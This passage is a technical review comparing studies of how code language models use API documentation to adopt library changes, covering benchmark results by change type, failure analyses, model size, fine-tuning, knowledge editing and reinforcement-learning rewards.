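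Other studies had already found that examples were the most useful part of the documentation. *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2023) tested CodeGen-350M, one of the smallest models for code, with prompts that covered exactly the functions it needed. On one set of problems, the model solved 13.1 percent on the first attempt when shown examples, 7.2 percent when shown the name, signature and description of each function, and 4.0 percent when shown the parameter lists.

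*When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test on 1,017 functions from four less common Python libraries. The models had seen little code that used these functions, though the functions weren't necessarily new. Each task gave the model a few lines of code that set up the inputs, along with the expected result, and asked for the missing call. For example, given the lists [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5, 6] and the result [5, 7, 9], the model should call the library's function for addition.

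When the prompt contained the right reference page, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved between 79 and 90 percent of the tasks, depending on the library. Removing the page's example lowered this to between 56 and 84 percent, while removing the description made little difference and removing the parameter list helped slightly. But Chen and colleagues had made each task by deleting one line from the page's example, and they left the complete example in the documentation. The model could solve the task by copying the missing line, so this result shows little about how well a model learns from an example of a different task.

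They addressed this in a follow-up with 133 functions from Ivy, a library that offers one interface to several machine learning libraries. These functions had more than one example, so the reference page could show a different example from the one in the task. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Model | No documentation | Full page | Page without its example | Example only |
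|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.6 | 83.5 | 84.2 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.6 | 79.0 | 82.7 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6 | 69.2 | 79.7 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44.4 | 66.2 | 78.2 | 62.4 |
| R1-Qwen32B | 57.9 | 85.0 | 83.5 | 74.4 |

Four of the five models did better without the example. The difference was one task for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 16 more of the 133 tasks without the example, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite solved 14 more. In the failures, Chen and colleagues found that models often missed how the example differed from the task and copied a usage that didn't fit.

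That seems to contradict NovelAPIBench, where fresh examples still worked best. The functions tested probably explain much of the difference. Ivy's functions are modeled on those of PyTorch and TensorFlow, so a model can often work out the call from the name, the signature and what it already knows, as the scores without any documentation suggest. An example then adds little and can mislead. NovelAPIBench tested functions the model couldn't use unaided, and provided two or three examples of each instead of one.

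Both studies support giving the model more than an example alone. In the Ivy test, every model scored 4 to 11 points lower with only the example than with the full page. If a prompt has room for only part of a reference page, the signature and a few varied examples are the parts to keep. Cutting the page off at a fixed length, as *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) does at 5,000 characters, can lose the examples, because many Python libraries put them at the end of the page.

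Examples also have to be up to date. Chen and colleagues planted errors in the documentation by adding the prefix `func_` to a function's name, either in the example or in the surrounding text, without changing the library. The prompt contained five reference pages picked by a search. The number of tasks GPT-4o mini solved fell by 3 percent in relative terms when the wrong name was in the text, and by 37 percent when it was in the example. The figures for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B were the same, and the two other models showed the same pattern much more weakly.

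Models didn't follow the example over the text when the wrong name was a synonym of the right one instead of a longer version of it. In that case, GPT-4o mini lost 3 percent with the error in the example and 14 percent with it in the text. But a renamed function often keeps much of its old name, as `torch.lstsq` did when it became `torch.linalg.lstsq`. If the developers update the signature on the reference page but not the example, a model may well copy the outdated call.

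## Deprecations, modifications and additions compared

The models that Ashik and colleagues tested followed deprecations best and modifications worst when the prompt included the documentation. The adoption and executable rates below are averages over the 11 models. The end-to-end rates come from adding up every model's counts, and the last column gives the same rate for prompts with only the update description.

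| Kind of change | Number of changes | Adoption rate | Executable rate | End-to-end rate | End-to-end rate, description alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecation | 45 | 94.8% | 77.2% | 73.1% | 30.7% |
| Modification | 128 | 87.1% | 58.2% | 49.6% | 35.4% |
| Addition | 97 | 96.7% | 63.7% | 61.0% | 32.8% |

CodeLlama-13B accounts for part of the gap, since only 17 of its answers to the 128 modifications ran. Without that model, the end-to-end rate is still lowest for modifications, at 53 percent, compared with 60 percent for additions.

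Ashik and colleagues suggest that modifications are hard for models to follow because they change so little. The function keeps its name and most of its call, with perhaps one new parameter or two swapped arguments. A model that writes the call it learned in training gets nearly all of it right, and the wrong detail is easy to miss. After a deprecation, the model only has to call the replacement function named in the prompt.

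The model often already knows the replacement function. `numpy.histogram`, for example, existed long before SciPy's developers removed their copy of it. Ashik and colleagues write that 27 of the 45 deprecated APIs predate December 2023. They probably mean the replacements, since almost any deprecated function is older than its deprecation. For those 27 changes, the models had probably seen the replacement in training and had little to learn from the documentation. The study has no separate results for the other 18, so some of the 73 percent may come from functions that weren't new to the models.

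The ranking of the three kinds of change also depends on the prompt. With the description alone, modifications had the highest end-to-end rate and deprecations the lowest. Adding the documentation raised the rate by 42 percentage points for deprecations, 28 for additions and 14 for modifications.

The hardest kind of change varied by model. Seven of the 11 models did worst on modifications, and together they wrote answers that ran for 50 percent of modifications and 73 percent of additions. The four DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models did worst on additions, writing answers that ran for 40 percent of them and 49 percent of modifications.

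### What still fails under the best prompt

The models did best when the prompt also asked them to reason first and check their code afterwards. Of the 2,970 answers to that prompt, 1,994 adopted the change and ran. Ashik and colleagues analysed the other 976, of which 195 did not adopt the change and 781 adopted it but failed to run. Of the 781, 44 are missing from the published execution counts, so the researchers evidently treated those as failures.

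| Kind of change | Answers | Did not adopt | Adopted but failed | Adopted and ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecation | 495 | 3 (0.6%) | 108 (21.8%) | 384 (77.6%) |
| Modification | 1,408 | 173 (12.3%) | 399 (28.3%) | 836 (59.4%) |
| Addition | 1,067 | 19 (1.8%) | 274 (25.7%) | 774 (72.5%) |

Modifications account for 173 of the 195 answers that did not adopt the change. Answers that adopted the change but still failed were about as common for modifications as for additions, so most of the 13-point gap between the two comes from answers in which GPT-5 mini, the judge, detected no sign of the modification.

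GPT-5 mini also sorted the failures into categories, using the update description, the answer and a definition of each category. Its labels matched the researchers' on 45 of the 50 failures they checked by hand. Because the sample is small, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between about 79 and 96 percent. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Failure | Answers | Share of its group | Share of all 976 failures |
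|---|---|---|---|
| **Did not adopt the change (195)** | | | |
| Ignored the change | 82 | 42.1% | 8.4% |
| Used only the old API | 32 | 16.4% | 3.3% |
| Mixed old and new | 24 | 12.3% | 2.5% |
| Irrelevant code and other cases | 57 | 29.2% | 5.8% |
| **Adopted it but failed to run (781)** | | | |
| Wrong parameters | 208 | 26.6% | 21.3% |
| Assumed behaviour the API does not have | 125 | 16.0% | 12.8% |
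| Missing setup or unsuitable context | 74 | 9.5% | 7.6% |
| Unrelated to the update | 374 | 47.9% | 38.3% |

Of the 82 answers that ignored the change, 75 concern modifications. In these, the model called the right function but did nothing with the parameters that had changed. Some of them may be perfectly good code. If `violinplot` had been one of the 270 changes, this answer would be correct in the new version of seaborn:

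```python
seaborn.violinplot(data=people, x="group", y="age")
```

The code doesn't set the smoothing, so it contains neither the old `bw` parameter nor the new ones. A judge looking for signs of the update would find none and could count the code as a failure.

The few failures on additions look different. In 12 of the 19, the model called a function that doesn't exist, and in the other 7 it ignored the new one. Ashik and colleagues print one case of a new function that GPT-4o mini ignored, the request for `numpy.unique_values`. These two lines show its call and the one the prompt asked for:

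```python
unique_values = np.unique(array)         # the model's answer
unique_values = np.unique_values(array)  # the requested function
```

Ashik and colleagues attribute this answer to the best prompt, but in their table GPT-4o mini has an adoption rate of 100 percent on additions under that prompt. It has one miss in 97 under each of the two simpler prompts with documentation. Either the example comes from one of those simpler prompts, or the judge accepted it. If the judge accepted it, the answer probably also counted as a success, because `np.unique` still works.

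The other printed example is a crash. `scipy.integrate.cubature` is a new function that estimates integrals, including integrals over several variables. GPT-4o mini used it to integrate the powers x⁰ to x⁹ from 0 to 1, which should give 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10. This is a shortened version of its call:

```python
cubature(f, a=[0], b=[1], rule='genz-malek', ...)
```

The `rule` parameter selects the method of calculation. Ashik and colleagues present `genz-malek` as a rule that the model invented, but SciPy's reference page for `cubature` lists it as an accepted value and uses it in an example with several variables. The crash more likely happened because the method needs at least two variables and this integral has one. The model seems to have combined the integral from one example on the page with the rule from another. That is a mistake about how the function works, but it can't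 come from an older version of `cubature`, because there was none.

Almost half of the 781 failures were unrelated to the API update. Ashik and colleagues attribute these mainly to Python syntax errors and other mistakes outside the API call.

### Why other benchmarks give a different order

Three other benchmarks have results by kind of change, and none of them gives the same order of difficulty. The table shows the easiest and hardest kind in each, with the share of problems solved.

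| Study | What the model gets | Easiest kind | Hardest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashik and colleagues | The function's name, a description of the change and the documentation | Deprecations, 73% | Modifications, 50% |
| Liu, Peng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Full documentation, for a problem that doesn't name the function | Modified functions, 75% | New functions, 71% |
| Liang and colleagues | Information about the API, for a problem that doesn't name the function | Newly stable functions, 66% | Changes in behaviour, 38% |
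| Misra and colleagues | The library's version number | Changes in behaviour, 55–65% | New features, 25–50% |

With the full documentation, five of the six models in NovelAPIBench scored 1 to 6 points higher on modified functions than on new ones, and the sixth scored about a point lower. With examples alone, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did better on the new functions, so here too the documentation affects which kind of function a model handles better. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did worse on new functions both in this benchmark and in the study by Ashik and colleagues.

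The tasks probably explain why modifications were easier here. To write the problems on modified functions, GPT-5 mini was given the old signature and a summary of the change, and told to require the updated interface. For example, the diffusers problem can't be solved without the new `output_type` parameter. Ashik and colleagues asked for any example that used the modified function, so a model could write a sensible one without using the part that had changed.

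Liang and colleagues gave ten models information about the API for each Rust problem. The models solved 65.8 percent of the problems on newly stable functions, 58.2 percent on changed signatures, 40.4 percent on deprecations and 38.0 percent on changes in behaviour. Newly stable functions are the closest match to additions, but the training data may already contain code that uses them, because Rust's developers first release many functions in an experimental form.

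The low score for deprecations is based on only 24 problems, so one problem moves a model's score by about 4 points. Scores ranged from 21 percent for DeepSeek-V3 to 75 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The task was also harder than an explicit request to use a named replacement.

Changes in an API's behaviour don't show in its signature, so a model can't copy them from there. Liang and colleagues had problems written so that the changed behaviour would affect the result, and added test cases meant to detect it. Each of the ten models solved fewer than half of these problems.

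Misra and colleagues found the opposite in GitChameleon 2.0, where models did best on changes in behaviour. The models had to recall each version's rules from training, and when a call is written the same way in every version, a model can often get it right without remembering how the versions differ. This category was also the smallest, so its success rate comes from few problems.

New features were the hardest category in GitChameleon 2.0, partly because they pose a different task from the additions in the study by Ashik and colleagues, where the prompt states that the new function exists and shows how to call it. In GitChameleon 2.0, the model has to remember when a feature appeared. For example, PyTorch 1.10 introduced `torch.special`, a set of mathematical functions, so the model has to solve a problem that specifies an earlier version without it, perhaps by using NumPy.

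Running the code is a poor test of whether a model followed a change in behaviour. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 60 documented changes, mostly of this kind, in Python, the JavaScript system Node.js and the database SQLite. For example, Python's `sum` has added floating-point numbers more accurately since version 3.12, so `sum([0.1] * 10)` now gives 1.0 instead of 0.9999999999999999. A program that compares new totals with ones stored from an older version may report a mismatch.

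In one experiment, Chen, Zhu and colleagues had models rewrite whole programs to suit the new version, then examined the wrong programs that ran without error on an ordinary input. An executable rate would count all of these as successes. When the output on that input was also checked, 52 percent of the wrong programs by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, still passed. Adding one unusual input, chosen with the release note in mind, cut this to 11 percent. GPT-5.6-luna, a newer low-cost OpenAI model, wrote few of these wrong programs, but 48 percent of them still passed with the extra input.

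### Outdated knowledge or weak coding

Ashik and colleagues argue that the failures result directly from models falling back on API patterns they memorised in training. Their categories support this for only a small part of the failures. Of the 976 failures, 56 (6 percent) contained the old API, either alone or alongside the new one, which is the clearest evidence of outdated knowledge. Another 38 percent were unrelated to the update. The remaining 56 percent could have come from outdated knowledge or from problems unrelated to the update.

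The results for deprecations, where the conflict with stored knowledge is most direct, also count against the claim. Under the best prompt, only 3 of 495 answers failed to adopt the replacement, while 108 adopted it but did not run. Most failures therefore came from errors elsewhere in the code.

Wrong parameters are especially hard to interpret. If a model writes `bw=1.5` for a version of seaborn that no longer accepts it, the parameter comes from an older version. Liu, Peng and colleagues report a different case, in which Qwen2.5-Coder-7B called SciPy's `black_tophat`, an image filter, with `axis=1`, and the function rejected the argument. No version of `black_tophat` has had an `axis` parameter, although many NumPy functions have one. The model may have carried the parameter over from those functions. That error would come from stored knowledge, but not from an outdated version of `black_tophat`.

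Different studies can also put the same failure in different categories. In another example from Liu, Peng and colleagues, the model called a pandas function correctly and received a set, which is an unordered collection. It then used the set to select columns from a table, which pandas doesn't allow. They classify this as a logic error, but under Ashik and colleagues' definitions it would count as misuse of the updated API, because the model made a wrong assumption about what the function returns.

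Qwen2.5-Coder-7B failed 100 of the 348 problems that Liu, Peng and colleagues set aside for a test with the full documentation. In 37 of the failures, the error was in the surrounding program. In another 33 the model used a different function or none, and in 12 it passed arguments that the function didn't accept. Most of the functions in this benchmark are new, so the model had no old versions to confuse with them. The 29 percent failure rate therefore suggests that weak coding, or difficulty applying unfamiliar documentation, would cause many failures even without that confusion.

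Separating the two causes requires a comparison in which only one of them varies. Liang and colleagues came close by including Rust problems on unchanged functions. The models' success rate was about 17 percentage points higher on these than on problems with changed functions, but more than a quarter of their answers on unchanged functions still failed.

They also split their problems by date, with 204 about changes from before the training cutoffs of five models and 220 about changes from after them:

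| Changes | Solved without information about the API | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 56.1% | 70.9% |
| After the cutoff | 32.5% | 41.4% |

Information about the API helped more when the models could already have seen the change in training. This could be because older knowledge interferes with newer documentation, or because models write better code with functions they have seen often. The two sets also contain different problems, and the later changes may have been harder to use.

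In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) produced a conflict more directly, by first finding out what a model would write. They gave three small Llama 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, ordinary Python exercises and recorded which functions and operators the models used. They then gave each exercise again with a statement that one of those functions or operators was deprecated, or that another function had replaced it. An answer that still contained the old one counted as following stored knowledge.

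All three models mostly kept their original choice. Each model had just written a solution with the function, so this is better evidence of stored knowledge than a failed run is. It still isn't conclusive, because a model told to avoid a function may keep it if it can't solve the exercise any other way, particularly when the prompt offers no replacement. The statements were also untrue, and a statement about a basic operator such as `+` is hard to believe. The prompts contained no documentation, so the result is weak evidence of how a model behaves when shown the new reference page.

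Bae and colleagues also checked whether the answers that followed the prompt were correct. They made any use of the deprecated function raise an error and reran the exercise's tests. Naming a replacement led to correct code less often than announcing the deprecation alone. So a model could switch from the deprecated function to an alternative and still fail to write a working program.

The signature test by Cipollone and colleagues could apply the same idea to real API changes. A researcher would ask each model to write a function's signature from memory, then show it the new documentation and ask for code. If a wrong parameter in the code matches the remembered signature, outdated knowledge is the likely cause. If the parameter appears in no version of the function, the model has misread the documentation or made the parameter up.

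An easier check would be to rerun every failed answer on the last release before the change. Code that works there is outdated, while code that fails there too contains some other mistake. The check would cover deprecations and modifications, which make up about two thirds of the 270 changes, but not additions, because the old release doesn't have the new function.

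## Model size, model family and training

If weak coding causes many of the failures, a better coding model should benefit more from the same documentation. Results from the four model families that Ashik and colleagues tested are consistent with this. With the documentation in the prompt, the families adopted API changes about equally often but differed widely in how often their code ran. The table's first two columns are the published averages, and the third comes from adding up the published counts.

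| Family | Adoption rate | Executable rate | End-to-end rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 98.6% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder (3 sizes) | 91.7% | 75.8% | 66.4% |
| CodeLlama (3 sizes) | 94.1% | 61.6% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (4 sizes) | 91.4% | 60.3% | 49.7% |

The open model families' adoption rates are within three points of each other, too close to rank given the judge's errors. Their executable rates differ by up to 15 points.

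CodeLlama's low average executable rate comes largely from its 13B model (13 billion weights). Only 14.3 percent of the modifications that model adopted ran without error, compared with 59.7 percent for the 7B model and 63.4 percent for the 34B model. Without the 13B model, the family's executable rate would be about 67 percent.

The weakness of the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models is more consistent. On additions, 38 to 47 percent of their answers that adopted the new API ran, compared with 71 to 78 percent for every other model. Most of this gap closed when the prompt also told them to check their work, so they evidently could write better code. DeepSeek made these models by training Qwen models on answers from its much larger R1 model. The Qwen models it started from were general or mathematical ones, which may be why the distilled models write weaker code.

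Liu, Peng and colleagues found an even wider spread among models of nearly the same size. The table shows the share of NovelAPIBench problems each model solved with the full documentation. Each model has its own problem set, but the sets overlap heavily.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Solved with full documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-Coder | 8 | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 | 71.4% |
| OpenCoder | 8 | 59.7% |
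| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 | 39.7% |

The R1 model came last even though it could write answers four times as long as the others, to leave space for its reasoning.

### What more weights add

Model size mattered most when the prompt contained little information. These are the end-to-end rates for each model Ashik and colleagues tested, calculated from their counts for all 270 changes.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Description alone | Description and documentation |
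|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 | 27.0% | 61.9% |
| | 6.7 | 29.6% | 68.1% |
| | 33 | 42.2% | 69.3% |
| CodeLlama | 7 | 24.4% | 61.9% |
| | 13 | 34.4% | 41.5% |
| | 34 | 40.7% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 | 13.0% | 32.2% |
| | 7 | 28.1% | 55.2% |
| | 14 | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| | 32 | 40.4% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | not published | 56.7% | 72.2% |

With the description alone, every increase in model size raised the rate. With the documentation, the gains mostly stopped at about 7 billion weights. Beyond that size, DeepSeek-Coder gained 1 point by its largest model and the R1 models gained 2, while CodeLlama lost 1 or 2. A larger model has probably learned more about a replacement function or its close relatives, so it can predict parameters that the description leaves out. The documentation gives those parameters to small models too.

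Very small models still did worse. DeepSeek-Coder adopted 72 percent of the modifications with 1.3 billion weights and 91 percent with 33 billion, and the 1.5-billion-weight R1 model had the lowest end-to-end rate of any model with either prompt.

Ashik and colleagues conclude that greater model size improves adoption but doesn't reliably improve the resulting code. They name one exception, the R1 models' executable rate on modifications, which they say rises steadily with size. In their table, however, that rate falls from 60.7 percent at 7 billion weights to 59.8 percent at 14 billion. No family's executable rate rises at every step in size for any of the three kinds of change.

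The comparison may understate the benefit of size because the researchers ran the largest model of each open family in 8-bit form. This stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory and can make a model slightly less accurate. They did not run the same models at full precision, so the effect on accuracy here is unknown.

NovelAPIBench shows a clearer benefit from size, though it also levels off. Liu, Peng and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 1,476 problems that all three had failed without documentation:

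| Information in the prompt | 7 billion weights | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 42.8% | 57.8% | 59.9% |
| Examples | 68.2% | 80.9% | 80.3% |
| Signature and examples | 70.5% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
| Everything | 71.6% | 85.0% | 85.4% |

Doubling the size from 7 to 14 billion weights added 13 points with the full documentation, and more than doubling it again added less than half a point. The gains more likely came from reading the documentation better or writing better code around the call than from stored knowledge of the functions, since none of the three models could solve these problems unaided.

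Model size made little difference without documentation. Before any filtering, the 7-billion-parameter model failed 92 percent of the problems three times in a row, and both larger models failed about 90 percent. Adding examples to the documentation helped more than using a larger model. The smallest model solved 70.5 percent of the problems with signatures and examples, while the largest solved 59.9 percent with signatures alone.

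### Small models that work around the change

Liu, Pandit and colleagues found a much larger gap between small open models and the leading commercial models of 2024. On CodeUpdateArena, they gave five models the documentation of each invented change and scored the answers with UPass, which counts only correct answers that depend on the change. The last column divides UPass by the ordinary pass rate, which gives the share of correct answers that used the new feature.

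| Model | UPass, no documentation | UPass, with documentation | Ordinary tests, with documentation | Correct answers that used the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.7% | 34.1% | 63.9% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.9% | 58.7% | 68.4% | 86% |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 4.4% | 6.7% | 32.0% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion | 2.9% | 10.3% | 35.1% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.5, 7 billion | 3.2% | 11.8% | 50.9% | 23% |

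Weak coding only partly explains the small models' low UPass scores. The newer DeepSeek-Coder passed the ordinary tests on about half the problems, but fewer than a quarter of its correct answers relied on the changed function. The rest would also have worked before the change. Even with five attempts at a problem, the model had a 22 percent chance of earning UPass at least once, compared with 72 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

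GPT-4 wrote the changes and the problems, which might have given it an advantage, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did better. The sizes of both commercial models are unpublished, so their lead could come from size, training data or training methods.

Ashik and colleagues also tested CodeLlama-7B and the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, which produced running code for 53 and 60 percent of the modifications. Their UPass scores are much lower, probably because UPass is a stricter test. In Ashik and colleagues' study, almost any working example of the named function was enough to pass.

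### Larger models and newer library versions

Larger and newer models also have more stored knowledge of libraries, but even they have less knowledge of recent versions. Cipollone and colleagues compared functions that stayed the same in every version they covered with functions that were added, removed or changed. They averaged scores from four tests of function names and parameters. None of the tests gave the model the full documentation, so the scores measure stored knowledge rather than how well models follow documentation.

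| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 63.3 | 54.7 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 70.5 | 62.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |

The largest Qwen3.5 model scored 14 to 17 points higher than the smallest on both changed and unchanged functions, but the gap between the two groups did not shrink. As the library versions got newer, scores on changed functions fell almost in parallel for all three sizes, while scores on unchanged functions stayed nearly flat. The three models share the same training data, so extra size helped them retain more of it but could not supply code that the data lacked.

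On PyTorch, the gap between unchanged and changed functions widened more for some commercial models than for others. Between the oldest and newest PyTorch versions, it grew from 7.5 to 24.8 points with GPT-5.1 and from 5.6 to 11.5 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse on changed functions even though their training cutoffs are later than every library version in the benchmark, and the gap widened towards the newest versions. For models whose cutoffs fell within the period the benchmark covers, scores on changed functions dropped by 4.8 points over the releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to the amount of code written for each version by the time of training.

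Documentation can therefore help even when a change predates a model's cutoff, and the next generation of models will probably still lag on the newest releases, though less severely. GPT-5.5, the newest model in the comparison, came out in April 2026, so the scores do not cover models from late 2026.

### Writing a change into the weights

Besides choosing a stronger model, developers can train the one they have. Training it on the API change is meant to remove the need for documentation in the prompt.

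Liu, Pandit and colleagues tried two kinds of fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a small set of chosen texts. One used the documentation of a change, and the other used worked solutions that applied the change. For the second, they repeated two solutions for the change and mixed in two for an unrelated change. They trained a separate version of the model for each change and tested it without documentation in the prompt. They also measured how the training affected general programming ability, using 82 problems from HumanEval, a standard test.

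| Model | UPass, untrained, documentation in prompt | UPass, trained on documentation | UPass, trained on solutions | HumanEval before training | HumanEval after training on solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 6.7% | 4.3% | 22.9% | 39.8% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion | 10.3% | 3.1% | 27.7% | 49.3% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.5, 7 billion | 11.8% | 3.6% | 29.4% | 67.1% | 37.3% |

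Training on the documentation taught the models little or nothing about the change. Training on solutions worked better for these small models than putting the documentation in the prompt, though their scores were still below GPT-4's 34.1 percent. It also made two of the three models lose about half of their ability to solve the general problems. A model that has to be retrained for every change and gets worse at other problems would be of little use in practice.

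The choice of training examples also mattered. When the researchers trained the newer DeepSeek-Coder only on solutions for API changes other than the one being tested, its UPass score was 9.6 percent, against 34.8 percent with the standard training mix on the same subset of problems. So most of the gain came from training on examples of the particular change.

In *CodeSync*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on real updates to 220 functions from six Python libraries. They used 3,300 test cases of three types and prepared another 2,200 samples for training. They conclude that models struggle with the updates even after training with methods such as DPO, which uses pairs of answers to teach a model to prefer the better one.

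More targeted methods try to alter only the weights that matter for one function. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, compared ten of them on three small models with 1.3 to 3 billion weights. Starting from the 145 pairs of deprecated and current functions that Wang, Huang and colleagues had collected, they found more than 900 cases per model where it still wrote the deprecated function in real code. After editing the model, they checked whether it wrote the new function in the same place and in different code, and whether its answers to unrelated prompts stayed the same.

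AdaLoRA, a form of fine-tuning, was the best method for making models write the new function, but it also changed many unrelated answers. Lin and colleagues reduced this side effect by measuring which layers mattered for every function and leaving those unchanged. Their version preserved unrelated answers 46 to 79 percent better than AdaLoRA, in relative terms, and was about as good at introducing the new function.

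They also explain why editing might be preferable to simply swapping the new name into the model's code, which had worked well for Wang, Huang and colleagues. A program that swaps names has to wait for the whole completion before checking for old functions, so the user can't watch the code appear. Swapping names also doesn't correct the parameters.

### Training a model to use documentation

Another approach is to keep the facts about each change in the prompt and train the model to use them better. This training could carry over to functions the model has never seen, so developers wouldn't have to repeat it for each release.

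Liu, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 1,502 NovelAPIBench problems about 722 functions, then tested it on 348 problems about 178 other functions. In ordinary fine-tuning, each training example consisted of a problem without documentation and its solution. In a method called RAFT, the training prompts also contained documentation for the right function and two others, in random order, but a fifth of the prompts left out the right function's documentation.

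| Training | Solved without documentation | Solved with full documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 71.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.3% | 82.8% |
| RAFT | 1.7% | 85.3% |

Both kinds of training raised the score by more than 11 points when the prompt included documentation, but the model still performed very poorly without it. Three methods of editing knowledge into the weights, trained on the same problems, produced no statistically significant gain. The training therefore improved how the model applied documentation but taught it almost nothing about the new functions. Training on problems about the tested functions did add some knowledge, raising the score without documentation by 17.6 points compared with training on other functions.

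Ordinary fine-tuning improved results when the test prompts included documentation, even though the training prompts contained none. Part of the gain may come from the model learning how the benchmark is scored. Solutions that reimplement the required function instead of calling the library count as failures, even if the code works. The model reimplemented the function in 6.9 percent of the test problems before training and 0.3 percent afterwards, so this change could account for up to 6.6 of the 11.5 points gained. Some of the gain may also come from familiarity with the problems' style, because one language model wrote both the training and test problems.

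The rest looks like a real improvement. Of the 37 failures in which the untrained model had called the function acceptably but made a mistake in the surrounding program, ordinary fine-tuning corrected 16 and RAFT corrected 24. RAFT solved 69 of the 100 problems that the untrained model had failed, but failed 20 that the untrained model had solved. The gains were nearly as large, at 10.0 and 11.2 points, on the 241 test problems whose functions were newer than the model. These figures come from one training run for each method on one model.

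### Reinforcement learning on old and new code

In *ReCode*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained models on a different task from the one they tested them on. They collected descriptions of API changes from the release notes of nine Python libraries, including NumPy, PyTorch and seaborn. For each change, GPT-4 wrote two short programs that do the same thing, one with the old API and one with the new. Five students with a background in software checked the programs and sent faulty ones back to GPT-4 with comments. The final set has 1,786 entries.

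In training, the model gets the description of the change and the old program and has to rewrite it for the new version. One entry concerns NumPy's `cross`, which calculates the cross product of two vectors. NumPy's developers deprecated its use with two-dimensional vectors, so the new program adds a zero as the third coordinate:

```python
a = np.array([1, 2])      # old
a = np.array([1, 2, 0])   # new
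```

Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task, receives a score (the reward) and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The model writes eight answers to each prompt. It gets 1 point for putting its reasoning and its code in the required format and loses 1 point otherwise. The code then earns a separate reward:

```
reward = -2                        if the code is not valid Python
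reward = 3.5 × similarity − 1.5    otherwise
```

The similarity runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when fewer edits would turn the model's code into the target program. A perfect match gets 2 points, and valid code with a similarity of 0.8 gets 1.3. The code never runs during training. Wu and colleagues argue that passing tests is the wrong goal for this task, because they want the model to learn to move code to a new version rather than to write correct code in general.

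Under this reward, a model that copied the old `cross` program unchanged would earn about 1.8 of the 2 points if the similarity counts characters, because that program is only six characters away from the target. A correct program written in a different style could earn much less.

The training method makes up for some of this by comparing the eight answers with one another:

```
advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight
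```

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If seven answers are unchanged copies and one is correct, the correct answer gets an advantage of about 2.5 and each copy gets about −0.4, however small the difference in reward.

The comparison also explains why Wu and colleagues got worse results with a stricter reward, which gave full marks only for an exact match with the target. When none of the eight answers matched, they often all received the same reward, so their advantages were zero and the model learned nothing from that prompt. Training with the exact-match reward raised the model's score by 1.1 points, compared with 7.4 for the similarity reward. Rewarding only the format lowered the score by 2.3 points.

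They trained the models with two algorithms, GRPO and a modified form of it called DAPO, and tested them on CodeUpdateArena with the documentation in the prompt. They measured general programming with HumanEval+, a more thorough version of HumanEval. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Model | Training | CodeUpdateArena | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | None | 67.3 | 84.1 |
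| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.4 | 70.2 |
| | Reinforcement learning, GRPO | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| | Reinforcement learning, DAPO | 78.7 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.5, 7B | None | 59.1 | 71.3 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.4 | 64.0 |
| | Reinforcement learning, GRPO | 63.6 | 67.7 |
| | Reinforcement learning, DAPO | 63.6 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | None | 75.7 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | None | 78.2 | not tested |

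Reinforcement learning improved both small models but lowered their general programming scores by 2 to 4 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data helped one model slightly, made the other worse, and lowered both models' HumanEval+ scores far more. Ordinary fine-tuning had worked well on NovelAPIBench, where the training and test problems were of the same kind. Here the models trained on rewriting programs and then had to write new functions from a description, which requires a skill that transfers between tasks.

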